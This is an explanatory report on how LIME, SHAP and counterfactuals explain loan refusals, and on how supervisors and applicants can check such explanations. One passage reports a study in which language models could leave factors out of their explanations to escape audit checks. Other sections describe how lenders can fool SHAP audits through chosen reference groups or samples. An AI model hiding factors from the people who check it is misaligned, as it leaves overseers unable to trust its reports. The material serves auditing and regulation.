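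Simple additive models also miss *interactions*, where the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a low income may be a much worse sign in someone with heavy debts. Designers can add a term for that pair of inputs and display it as a small table, but every added term makes the model harder to read.

*Gradient boosting* detects interactions between variables automatically. It adds together many small decision trees, often hundreds, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Hardly anyone could read the combined model, even though each tree is easy to read on its own. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, gradient boosting was by far the most common type of model, accounting for 32% of all reported uses of AI.

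The ICO found that some banks and insurers use a readable model for decisions about customers and train an opaque "challenger" model on the same data, to compare results or choose inputs. If the challenger's results contribute to actual decisions, the ICO expects the firm to hold it to the same standards of explanation.

### One refusal, eight scores

Suppose a bank uses a boosted model with a pass mark of 50. An applicant earns €24,000 a year, owes €18,000 and has missed three payments in the past three years. A typical applicant, with the median value for each input, earns €34,000, owes €8,000 and has missed one payment. The model gives the first applicant 30 points, so the bank refuses her. It gives the typical applicant 60.

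Nobody at the bank can understand the model by inspecting it, but an analyst can run it as often as she likes. She replaces some of the applicant's values with typical ones and records the model's score each time. In the table, I stands for income, D for debt and H for the history of missed payments.

| Inputs with the applicant's own values | Score | Decision | Weight in LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
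| None | 60 | Approve | 1/8 |
| I | 55 | Approve | 1/4 |
| D | 50 | Approve | 1/4 |
| H | 58 | Approve | 1/4 |
| I and D | 35 | Refuse | 1/2 |
| I and H | 53 | Approve | 1/2 |
| D and H | 45 | Refuse | 1/2 |
| I, D and H | 30 | Refuse | 1 |

The notation v(S) means the score when the inputs in the set S have the applicant's values and the rest have the typical ones. For example, v(ID) is 35.

An explanation has to account for the 30-point gap between the typical applicant and this one, but the effect of one factor can depend on another. Her low income lowers her score by 5 points if her debts are typical (from 60 to 55), but by 15 if they are her real debts (from 50 to 35). There is therefore more than one correct answer to how much her income lowered her score.

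### LIME: a simple model around one case

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. "Model-agnostic" means the method works on any model, because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

The computer first makes many variations of the case and runs the real model on each. It gives each variation a weight, which is higher the closer the variation is to the original. It then looks for a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, that reproduces these results as well as possible. The explanation consists of the inputs with the largest effects in the simple model. In symbols, the computer chooses the simple model g that minimises

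Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all variations z. The real model's output is f(z), the simple model's is g(z), and π(z) is the weight. Ribeiro and colleagues calculated the weight as exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original case and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The last term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity to keep g simple. When they explained decisions about text, for instance, they limited the number of words in the explanation.

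In the loan example there are only eight variations, so the analyst can use them all. Let every swapped input halve the weight, as in the last column of the table. The best-fitting simple model is then

score ≈ 65.8 − 11.7 I − 18.7 D − 4.0 H

where each letter is 1 if the input has the applicant's own value and 0 if it has the typical one. Debt has the largest effect and income the next largest. For the applicant herself the formula gives 31.4, close to her real score of 30. For the typical applicant it gives 65.8 instead of 60, a larger error that LIME tolerates because the case is far away. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that a user can measure such errors and report them with the explanation, which would be a useful habit for a bank.

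The analyst's choice of weights affects the result. If every swap cut the weight to a tenth instead of a half, the three effects would be −14.1, −21.8 and −4.7. Models with many inputs have too many possible variations to try them all, so LIME draws a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines the uncertainty this sampling adds.

LIME can still be very useful to a developer. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a pattern peculiar to that collection and would probably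 have failed on messages from anywhere else.

### SHAP: dividing up the gap

SHapley Additive exPlanations (SHAP) uses a formula from game theory for sharing a game's winnings among players who contributed unequally. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and divides the gap between the typical score and the applicant's score among them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same additive form, and proposed SHAP as a common standard for them.

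The calculation starts with the typical applicant's 60 points and switches the inputs to the real applicant's values one at a time. If income is switched first, then debt, then missed payments, the score falls from 60 to 55, then 35, then 30, so debt lowers it by 20 points. If debt is switched first, the score falls from 60 to 50, so debt lowers it by only 10. The three inputs can be switched in six orders, in which debt lowers the score by 20, 23, 10, 10, 23 and 13 points. The average is 16.5, so the *Shapley value* of debt is −16.5. The same procedure gives −10 for income and −3.5 for missed payments, and the three values add up to exactly −30.

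The general formula for an input i, in a model with n inputs, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For debt, the formula gives

⅓(50 − 60) + ⅙(35 − 55) + ⅙(45 − 58) + ⅓(30 − 53) = −16.5

The result is also easy to interpret in this case. Low income alone lowers the score by 5 points and high debt alone by 10, but together they lower it by 25, 10 more than the sum. Shapley values split this extra penalty equally, 5 points to each. Debt and missed payments together bring a smaller extra penalty of 3 points, also split equally.

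Lundberg and Lee justified the formula by three properties. The contributions add up to the model's output, an input that is missing from the case gets no share, and an input's share never falls if the model changes so that the input matters more. Only Shapley values have all three. LIME with its usual settings does not guarantee the first, which *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes as the property that sets Shapley values apart. In the loan example, LIME's three effects add up to −34.3, although the real gap is 30 points. Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's own procedure return Shapley values. These weights force the simple model's output to match the real model's exactly for both the typical applicant and the real applicant.

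This proof concerns how to divide a total consistently. It doesn't show that the model computed anything resembling a 16.5-point deduction for debt.

Analysts must also decide what "without this input" means, because most models can't run with an input left blank. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses the average score of everyone who shares the applicant's known values. That is hard to compute, so in practice analysts often assume that the inputs are independent and fill the gaps with values from other people. The loan example simplifies this further by filling every gap with values from one typical applicant. A different comparison would give a different explanation, much as it does under the American rules on principal reasons. If the bank compared the applicant with somebody who had just passed with 50 points, the contributions would have to add up to −20.

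The number of model runs needed doubles with each added input, from eight for three inputs to more than a million for 20. Practical versions of SHAP therefore use approximations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes one called Tree SHAP, designed for models built from decision trees, including the boosted models that financial firms favour.

### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that flips the decision

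In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without describing the model's internal workings. Companies could therefore give such explanations without revealing much of their algorithm.

The computer searches for an altered application x′ that is as close as possible to the real application x but receives the desired score y′. It minimises

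λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the altered application's score is from the desired score, y′, and the second measures how far the altered application is from the real one. The computer raises λ step by step, giving the first term more weight, until the altered application's score is close enough to y′.

The distance d has to make euros comparable with missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by the input's *median absolute deviation*, which is how far a typical person is from the median, and adding up the results. If this deviation is €4,000 for debt, €8,000 for income and one for missed payments, a €4,000 change in debt counts as much as an €8,000 change in income or one missed payment. Adding up the changes this way also tends to produce answers that alter only one or two inputs, which are easier to understand.

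The table of eight scores shows that with typical debt and everything else unchanged, the applicant would have scored 53, and the bank would have approved the loan. A typical income alone would have raised her score only to 45, and a typical payment history alone only to 35. If the score rises evenly as debts fall, it reaches 50 when she owes about €9,300, a distance of 2.2, so she wouldn't have needed to reduce her debts to €8,000.

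She would also have passed, with a score of exactly 50, if she had a typical income and payment history but still owed €18,000. This change is larger, at a distance of 3.25, so a search for the nearest counterfactual would leave it out. But someone who is about to start a better-paid job, and whose missed payments will soon be too old to count, might find it more useful than advice to pay off €8,700. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several counterfactuals for this reason.

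The choice of distance can change the advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. With a crude measure of distance, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, although American grade averages normally go up to only about 4. With the measure described above, the same student could have kept the 2.7 but would have needed a better exam score.

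Counterfactuals can also expose discrimination. In the five-student example, the two black students would have needed a higher exam score and to be white. The counterfactuals for the three white students didn't include race, even though the same network scored all five. A counterfactual that includes race is therefore evidence that race affected the result, but race may have affected the result even when the counterfactual omits it.

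### Three sentences for the same letter

The bank could turn each result into a sentence for the applicant.

| Method | Sentence in the refusal letter |
|---|---|
| LIME | "For applications close to yours, the amount you owe had the largest effect on the score, followed by your income." |
| SHAP | "Compared with a typical applicant, you lost 16.5 points for your debts, 10 for your income and 3.5 for your missed payments." |
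| Counterfactual | "We would have approved your loan if you had owed €9,300 or less and everything else had been the same." |

All three sentences accurately describe the eight scores, but the SHAP sentence could easily mislead her about what to do next. She has 30 points and needs 50. If she believes that typical debts would give her back 16.5 points, she will expect a score of 46.5 and conclude that paying off her debts isn't worth the trouble. Paying them off would actually bring her to 53. The scores differ because the Shapley value averages the effect of her debts over all the orders in which the inputs could change, whereas she would be changing only her debts, with her income and payment history as they are.

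The counterfactual is correct advice, but it omits most of the reasons. Her income lowered her score regardless of her debts, yet it is missing from the explanation. If the bank had recorded her income wrongly, she would have no reason to check it.

Methods such as LIME and SHAP produce feature attributions, which identify what contributed to a decision. An applicant who wants to find mistakes needs this information. To reapply, an applicant needs a counterfactual, which identifies what would have been enough to change the decision. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a counterfactual alone may not be enough in the EU, but the bank could give both in two sentences: "Your debts lowered your score most, followed by your income and your missed payments. If you had owed €9,300 or less and everything else had been the same, we would have approved your loan."

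The second sentence holds only for the model that the bank used that day, so a customer who spends a year paying off debts may find that a new model has a different threshold. "Everything else the same" may also be unrealistic. If she sells her car to pay the debt and then can't get to work, her income will fall too. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their method treats the inputs as independent, and argued that an accurate account of how the inputs affect one another would be extremely hard to build and to explain to the public.

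### What firms use, and what a supervisor would see

Firms mostly report using attribution. In the Bank of England survey, 81% of firms already using AI had some method of explaining it, and over half used three or more. The most popular were *feature importance*, at 72%, and SHAP, at 64%. Feature importance ranks inputs by their overall effect on the model's predictions. One common way to measure it is to shuffle an input's values among applicants, such as their debts, and see how much less accurate the model becomes. Banks surveyed by the European Banking Authority in 2023 also used counterfactuals, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

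These figures suggest that many firms already have the tools to work out what contributed to a decision. But they cover every use of AI in the firms, including fraud detection and internal processes, so they don't show what refused customers receive.

A supervisor who examines the same loan model needs a global explanation, because one applicant's letter reveals little about how the bank treats everyone else. The bank could calculate Shapley values for 10,000 past applications and report their average size for each input. Suppose the averages are 9 points for missed payments, 8 for debt and 5 for income. Missed payments would then matter most across all applicants, although they mattered least for the woman in the example. Ribeiro and colleagues warned of this difference between global and local importance, so a bank can't base its letters on the global ranking.

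The supervisor would also want to see how the score changes with each input. For a *partial dependence plot*, the bank sets everyone's debts to €1,000 and averages the scores, then does the same for €2,000, and so on. The curve should fall as debts rise. If it rose between €20,000 and €25,000, the bank would have to explain why. The averages include unlikely cases, such as a student with no income who owes €50,000. An *accumulated local effects* plot avoids most of these by measuring how the score responds to small changes in debt only among people whose real debts are near each level. Both plots show averages, which can hide opposite effects in different groups, so the bank might add separate curves for individual applicants.

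Finally, the supervisor should ask about interactions. In the loan model, having both low income and high debt lowers the score by 10 points more than their separate effects combined. This extra deduction may be sound, if borrowers with both problems default much more often, or it may be an accident of a few cases in the training data. The bank can check this against its records. Without the deduction, the applicant would have scored 40 and the bank would still have refused her, but someone with the same income and debts and a typical payment history would have scored 45 instead of 35. The SHAP sentence in the letter doesn't show the interaction, because SHAP divides the 10 points between her income and her debts.

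## Can a regulator tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

A supervisor can easily check some sentences in a refusal letter. If the bank wrote that it would have approved the loan had the applicant owed €9,300, the supervisor can run the model with that debt and see whether the score reaches 50. The sentence "you lost 10 points for your income" is much harder to check, because the 10 is an average over several runs that an analyst chose, not the output of any single run.

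### Why there is usually no answer key

Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so even an expert with full access could not find one. If the decision is about an applicant, LIME describes how the model behaves on inputs close to the applicant's, while SHAP compares the applicant with a reference population. Both describe real properties of the model, and there is no mathematical basis for calling either one the true reason.

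This argument applies only to summaries of the model's behaviour. Anyone with access to the loan model can confirm the eight scores, and analysts disagree only when they reduce those scores to three contributions.

For a few models, an explanation can be checked against the truth. In a generalised additive model, each input's true contribution is visible, and SHAP recovers it, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* Researchers also create artificial datasets for which they know how much each input matters. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a study of this kind in which Tree SHAP performed worse as the datasets became more complex. A method's success on a simple model is therefore weak evidence that it works on a model too complex to read.

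### Four substitute tests

Without an answer key, researchers check whether an explanation has properties that a true one ought to have.

One test is to remove the features named as important and see how the output changes. Suppose the letter names only the applicant's debts. If the tester replaces them with typical debts, the score rises from 30 to 53, so the debts mattered and the letter passes this version of the test. The tester can also keep her debts and make everything else typical. The score then just reaches the pass mark of 50, so the debts alone don't account for the refusal and the letter fails this version.

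A tester can also use an attribution to predict how the score will change when inputs are replaced. Each prediction in the table is the sum of the contributions that LIME or SHAP assigned to the replaced inputs.

| Inputs replaced with typical values | Actual rise in score | Rise predicted from LIME | Rise predicted from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 23 | 18.7 | 16.5 |
| Income | 15 | 11.7 | 10 |
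| Missed payments | 5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| All three | 30 | 34.3 | 30 |

LIME is more accurate when any single input changes, and SHAP is exactly right when all three change together, so which is more faithful depends on which changes the tester counts.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that this is a general problem. They analyse eight published tests and prove that three of them, including both versions of the removal test, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, each test checks a different claim about the model, rather than measuring one quantity with different amounts of error. The word "faithful" alone doesn't specify which claim an explanation makes. The single changes are the right test for a letter that advises someone to pay off debts, while the last row is the right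 test for a letter that divides up the whole gap.

Removing features can also produce unrealistic applicants, for whom the model's output may be arbitrary. Researchers can avoid this by retraining the model without the named features and measuring how much accuracy it loses. *Order in the Court* reports that in a 2019 study using this approach, explanations based on gradients (how quickly the output changes with each input) did no better than random rankings. But retraining produces a different model from the one that refused the loan, so this approach is better for comparing explanation methods than for investigating a letter.

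Another test is to scramble the model and see whether the explanation changes. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on breast cancer data until it was 96% accurate, then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels, which left it nothing to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. SHAP may have described both classifiers correctly, but a reader could not have told from the explanations which one had learned anything. An explanation that does change passes this test but could still be wrong.

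A third test is to *repeat the explanation on near-identical inputs*. According to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued in 2018 that similar inputs should receive similar explanations, and found that common methods did poorly. If two applicants whose debts differ by €50 receive different main reasons, a supervisor should ask why. The model may have a sharp threshold between the two amounts, in which case the different reasons are faithful. A bank that told everyone "your debts were too high" would also pass this test, even if that was false for many of them.

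Finally, a tester can *compare methods*. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed over which features mattered most, in what order and in which direction. In a separate study, they showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

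Agreement between explanation methods would not prove much either. LIME and SHAP rank the three inputs in the loan example identically, but both rely on the same artificial applicants, so they could easily be wrong in the same way.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation techniques that supervisors should know about. The loan model can illustrate all of them.

| Limitation | What can go wrong | Illustration |
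|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation misdescribes the model's actual decision | LIME's simple model gives the typical applicant 65.8 points instead of 60 |
| Instability and sensitivity | A small change in the data produces a very different explanation | An extra €50 of debt changes the main reason, although the model has no threshold there |
| Inability to generalise | The explanation doesn't hold for a wider population | Missed payments mattered least for this applicant but most across all applicants |
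| No ground truth | No accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete | LIME and SHAP each win on different rows of the table above |
| Misleading interpretations | A misleading explanation looks plausible | She reads that debts cost her 16.5 points and expects typical debts to bring her to 46.5, not 53 |

A supervisor with access to the model can measure most of these problems. But no measurement will supply the missing ground truth, so somebody has to decide what the explanation should describe.

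### Changing only the reference group

So far SHAP has compared the applicant with a typical applicant who earns €34,000. Suppose the bank instead compares her with people who earn €24,000, as she does, and have typical debts and payment records. The model gives such a person 55 points, so the gap to explain is now 25 points.

The applicant differs from the reference group only in debt and missed payments, so the inputs can be switched in two orders. If debt goes first, the score falls from 55 to 35 and then to 30. If missed payments go first, it falls from 55 to 53 and then to 30. Debt lowers the score by 20 or 23 points, an average of 21.5, and missed payments lower it by 5 or 2, an average of 3.5. Income gets zero because it is the same for both.

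The bank could do the same with her debts or her payment record.

| Reference group | Its score | Debt | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical applicants | 60 | −16.5 | −10 | −3.5 |
| Typical, but with her income | 55 | −21.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Typical, but with her debts | 50 | 0 | −15 | −5 |
| Typical, but with her payment record | 58 | −18 | −10 | 0 |

All four calculations are correct, and they use the same model, applicant and method. A lender that is allowed to choose the reference group can therefore remove any one of the three reasons from the letter. It could present the choice as a courtesy by writing, "We compared you with people in your income bracket."

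Her income affected her score despite the zero for income. With a typical income and nothing else changed, she would have scored 45 instead of 30.

The choice of reference data can also hide discrimination. If a model penalised older applicants, a bank could compare each of them with people of the same age, and age would never appear in a letter. Bordt and colleagues built a small example with two population groups. When they restricted the reference data to the applicant's own group, almost all of the attribution moved from one feature to another.

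The commentary on Regulation B gives its two comparison groups only as examples, so a lender may choose another. But it does not allow a lender to omit a principal reason. Omitting income would break that rule only if income was a principal reason, which again depends on the comparison. According to Shanklin and colleagues, in 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its two circulars on AI and credit refusals. The withdrawal did not affect the commentary.

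European law may offer better protection here. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the applicant must be able to understand which of her data the lender used. A list of the inputs doesn't depend on a reference group, so income would have to appear on it whatever its Shapley value.

### Explanations built to hide a forbidden feature

A lender that sets out to deceive can build a model that discriminates against real people but not against the artificial applicants that LIME and SHAP rely on. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* describes earlier research that used this method to produce harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations for biased models.

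A company can also distort the explanation without changing the model, by choosing the reference data. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) considers a company whose model treats two groups differently and an auditor who uses SHAP to check whether the model relies directly on a sensitive feature, such as sex or race. The auditor can query the model, but the company supplies the sample of cases. In 46 trials on four datasets, a carefully chosen sample reduced the apparent importance of the sensitive feature by a median of about 90% on two datasets and about 50% on the other two. The auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect the selection.

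Newer research has found a weakness at an earlier stage, when developers prepare the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that the way developers encode a feature, for example by grouping ages into bands or combining racial categories, can change its SHAP importance. It also shows that a developer can choose the grouping deliberately to make a model seem to rely less on a protected feature. An auditor would find it hard to prove intent, because developers routinely group data like this for ordinary reasons.

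### What the theorems rule out

These experiments leave open the possibility that a better method would solve the problem. Several theorems limit that hope.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods such as SHAP, whose contributions add up to the difference between the model's score for a case and a reference score. It shows that someone who sees only these contributions cannot be sure of doing better than guessing when predicting how a neural network or other flexible model would respond to a change, for instance whether a higher income would raise the score.

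A model with income as its only input shows why. If the reference person scores 60 and the applicant scores 30, SHAP must give income a contribution of −30. That contribution is the same whether earning another €1,000 would raise her score, lower it or leave it unchanged, because it depends only on the two scores and not on how the model behaves at incomes near hers.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows that this does not follow in general, and the zero for income in the loan example is a counterexample. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it.

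The theorem concerns guarantees that must hold for every model of a flexible type. Explanations may be much more reliable for a particular model, and Günther and colleagues, who last revised their paper in November 2026, examined when that helps. They call an explanation *informative* if it rules out some of the ways the model might treat other people, beyond those the decision already rules out. Suppose an applicant knows only that the bank uses a decision tree, which may be of any depth. She can learn nothing from her SHAP values about the tree's decisions on any finite list of other applicants, because for every possible set of decisions on that list, some tree would produce it and still give her the same score and SHAP values. If she knows a limit on the tree's depth, the SHAP values become informative.

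Similarly, a counterfactual explanation tells the applicant about a change that would have led to approval. If the model can be arbitrarily complex, this is informative only if the change is the nearest one, because it then means that the model refuses every application closer to hers. A regulator could therefore ask lenders to show that their search found the nearest change, which many practical search methods cannot guarantee.

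The definition is generous, since ruling out even a tiny range of behaviour is enough to meet it. These results show when an explanation provides no evidence about the rest of the model, but they don't show how useful an explanation is when it does provide some.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyses auditors who see only decisions and explanations, as a consumer group would if it collected a bank's letters to applicants. To check an explanation that is meant to hold for one applicant and others very similar to them, the auditor needs to see some of those similar applicants. If each explanation covers a hundred times fewer people, the auditor needs roughly a hundred times more cases.

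The regions can be extremely small. In one example the researchers constructed, every explanation in the form of a weighted sum either contradicts the model for at least a sixth of the people it covers or covers a tiny share of the population, at most about one person in 1.2 billion with 20 inputs. For LIME and similar methods, this means that collecting letters will often not be enough and the auditor will need access to the model. The analysis doesn't cover SHAP, which has no clear region of this kind.

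With that access, explanations can speed up an audit. *XAudit* (Yadav, 2022) found counterfactuals extremely helpful to an auditor who can choose which cases to submit, at least for linear classifiers. In such a model, the nearest counterfactual lies straight across the boundary between approval and refusal, so a single counterfactual shows how heavily the model weighs each input relative to the others.

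### When explainer and recipient have opposed interests

How much this matters depends on who is explaining to whom. A developer who uses SHAP to find out why an image classifier mislabels dogs wants the true reason. She can try five methods, use their disagreements to find possible causes, and test each cause by changing the picture. If an explanation is wrong, she loses an afternoon. Bordt and colleagues call this a *cooperative* setting and accept that post hoc explanations are useful in it.

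A loan refusal is *adversarial* because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank, which gives the bank an incentive to choose one that is hard to contest. The applicant receives one letter and cannot run the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can find an explanation that suits it without falsifying anything, because it has so much freedom in choosing the explanation method and its settings, the model and the reference data.

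Their experiments show how wide that freedom is. On a standard German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) made the same prediction in 94% of cases, yet even when they agreed, SHAP could explain the prediction differently for each model. The experiments are from 2022, but some used boosted trees, which financial firms still favour.

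A bank could end up selecting explanations for being hard to challenge without anyone there intending to deceive. For example, its compliance team might try four respectable explanation methods on past refusals and keep the one that leads to the fewest complaints, and every letter would still be defensible.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for finding discrimination, but it doesn't help the applicant, who still needs a reason and will act on the one she gets. Somebody therefore has to check the bank's letters as well.

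A supervisor can also reject some explanations even though no single one is uniquely true. Suppose the bank's letter told the applicant that missed payments were the main reason for the refusal. The bank could get that result by comparing her with someone who shares her income and debts, but the model would refuse that person too, with 35 points. If the rules require a reference person whom the bank would have approved, no mixture of her values and typical ones makes missed payments the main reason. The supervisor could then reject the letter as false without deciding which of the remaining explanations is best.

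### How far access, fixed rules and reruns help

The most important power that supervisors have and applicants lack is to demand access to the model. An examiner could draw 200 refusal letters at random and test every statement that can be checked by running the model a few times, such as "a debt of €9,300 would have led to approval". If all the statements hold, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that no more than about 1.5% of the bank's letters contain a false statement of this kind.

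The examiner must also check that she is testing the right model, for example by comparing its scores with those the bank recorded at the time. She should work mainly from real applications with small, realistic changes, because a model built to deceive might detect artificial ones. Full access to the source code and training data would help her find deliberate tampering, but as Bordt and colleagues point out, she would still struggle to show that one reasonable choice of model or settings was wrong.

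Access is harder to get when the bank has bought its model from another company. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that such providers may be reluctant to explain how their models work. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a firm must not treat an outside model as fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it.

A supervisor can also *fix the method and the reference group in advance*. The bank then can't choose a different comparison for each applicant, which prevents the trick with the missing income. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo have proposed a procedure that a supervisor could fix in this way. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it groups related inputs into factors that a customer would recognise, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile using Shapley values, and reports the factors with the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues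 find that the purpose of a refusal notice justifies some of these choices but doesn't settle others.

Even if the supervisor fixes the rules, the bank can still choose its model. Günther and colleagues cite 2024 research in which developers built models and their explanations together so that the explanations always looked harmless. A bank that knows the official method could do this too, or encode its data to suit the method. The supervisor could make this harder by also fixing how the bank groups its data and by checking a sample of letters against a second reference group that the bank doesn't know about.

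Finally, a supervisor can *rerun the explanation*. This catches invented numbers and errors in the code. It doesn't catch a biased reference group, because repeating the calculation with the same group hides income's influence again. In the experiments by Laberge and colleagues, auditors could reproduce the misleading attributions from the sample the company had supplied. The supervisor should therefore draw the sample herself from the bank's full records. She also has to allow for chance differences, since some standard SHAP software randomly picks only 100 reference cases from any larger dataset.

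No supervisor can check every factor, and if she tests only those that the letters mention, a bank can avoid scrutiny by leaving a factor out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied this incentive in five language models on four benchmarks. Reserving a small share of the checks for factors chosen without regard to the explanation removed the incentive to hide factors. A supervisor with time for ten checks per letter might use eight on the reasons the bank gave and two on factors such as age or postcode, whether or not the letter mentions them.

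## Do lay people understand explanations, and can they use them?

Even if a supervisor confirms that every sentence in a refusal letter is true, the letter can still fail the applicant. She might feel informed, understand the decision well enough to answer questions about it correctly, spot an error such as a debt that isn't hers, or contest the refusal and win. She might also learn to accept the system's sound decisions and doubt its unsound ones. Studies often merge these five outcomes, and many measure only whether people feel informed, by asking them to rate an explanation.

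### An experiment on credit refusals

An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports an experiment in which 8,860 UK adults each saw five invented credit applications. Participants imagined that they were the applicant and knew that the algorithm making the decisions could make mistakes. They earned money for judging correctly whether to accept or challenge each decision.

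Two of the decisions were correct, and the other three were wrongful refusals. One refusal was based on a debt collection record that the applicant's profile contradicted. Another was based entirely on debt collection accounts, although the applicant earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of the available credit. In the last, the algorithm did not factor in the applicant's income of £280,000.

Each participant received one of four explanations. A *data list* showed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from, and the average among past applicants. A *feature list* showed only the inputs the algorithm considered, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt. A third version combined elements of both, and a fourth added the exact rule behind the decision. The table gives percentages for the data list and percentage-point differences from it for the other three.

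| Outcome | Data list | Feature list | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the refusal based on a wrong record | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Knew which factor mattered most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
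| Thought the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about the algorithm's logic felt better informed and could name the most important factor more often, but they challenged fewer wrongful refusals. Adding the rule reduced challenges the most. Among participants who saw the combined explanation, 71% challenged the refusal based on one factor, compared with 59% when the rule was added. Belton and colleagues suspect that a stated rule leads people to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of asking whether the rule is any good, but they did not design the experiment to test this.

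More than 90% of participants in every group judged the two correct decisions correctly, so those with the data list weren't just challenging everything. But their lead in the overall score depends on the mix of cases, because two of the three mistakes were in the algorithm's logic. If most real mistakes are wrong records, participants with the feature list would score slightly higher. The study also used a small decision tree, gave every participant some explanation, and included a refused applicant earning £280,000, which is rare.

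Even so, a lender that chose its letter by asking customers whether it gave enough information would have picked the version with the rule, which was the worst at helping them catch wrongful refusals. The FCA has no rule specifically about explaining AI, but its Consumer Duty requires firms, where appropriate, to test how well their communications work.

### Reading more than the explanation contains

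Lay readers usually understand what an explanation tells them better than they recognise what it leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) describes an experiment with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They saw explanations of simple models that predicted the risk of a disease and judged statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The researchers used transparent models to guarantee that every explanation was faithful.

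When the explanation contained the answer, participants did best with a plot of how the prediction changed as two inputs varied, answering correctly 85% of the time. They were right 68% of the time with a chart of feature importance and 53% with a counterfactual. They did worst, at 50%, when they saw the model itself as a tree or an equation. A model that an engineer can read may therefore still be a poor explanation for a citizen.

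Participants often answered questions even when the explanation did not contain the answer. Counterfactuals did best on these questions, but even with them only 39% of participants recognised that they could not tell, little more than the third expected from guessing. Participants who answered wrongly were also more confident than those who recognised that they could not tell.

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) examined how such mistakes arise, using applications for a higher credit card limit. The study began with interviews of nine lay people. One looked at a SHAP chart in which three features had counted against the applicant and concluded, "their values were low and we need to increase them". The chart did not show this, because a feature can also lower a score when its value is too high. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that the contributions alone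 cannot determine whether to raise or lower the value. Seven of the nine also assumed that the features changed in a counterfactual had mattered most to the original decision.

In a follow-up experiment with 316 people, those who saw only a SHAP chart correctly answered 67.6% of the questions whose answers were in the chart. When the chart didn't contain the answer, they recognised this only 28.7% of the time. A regulator that tested letters by asking readers only about what the letters contain would miss most of this misunderstanding.

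### Attributions against counterfactuals

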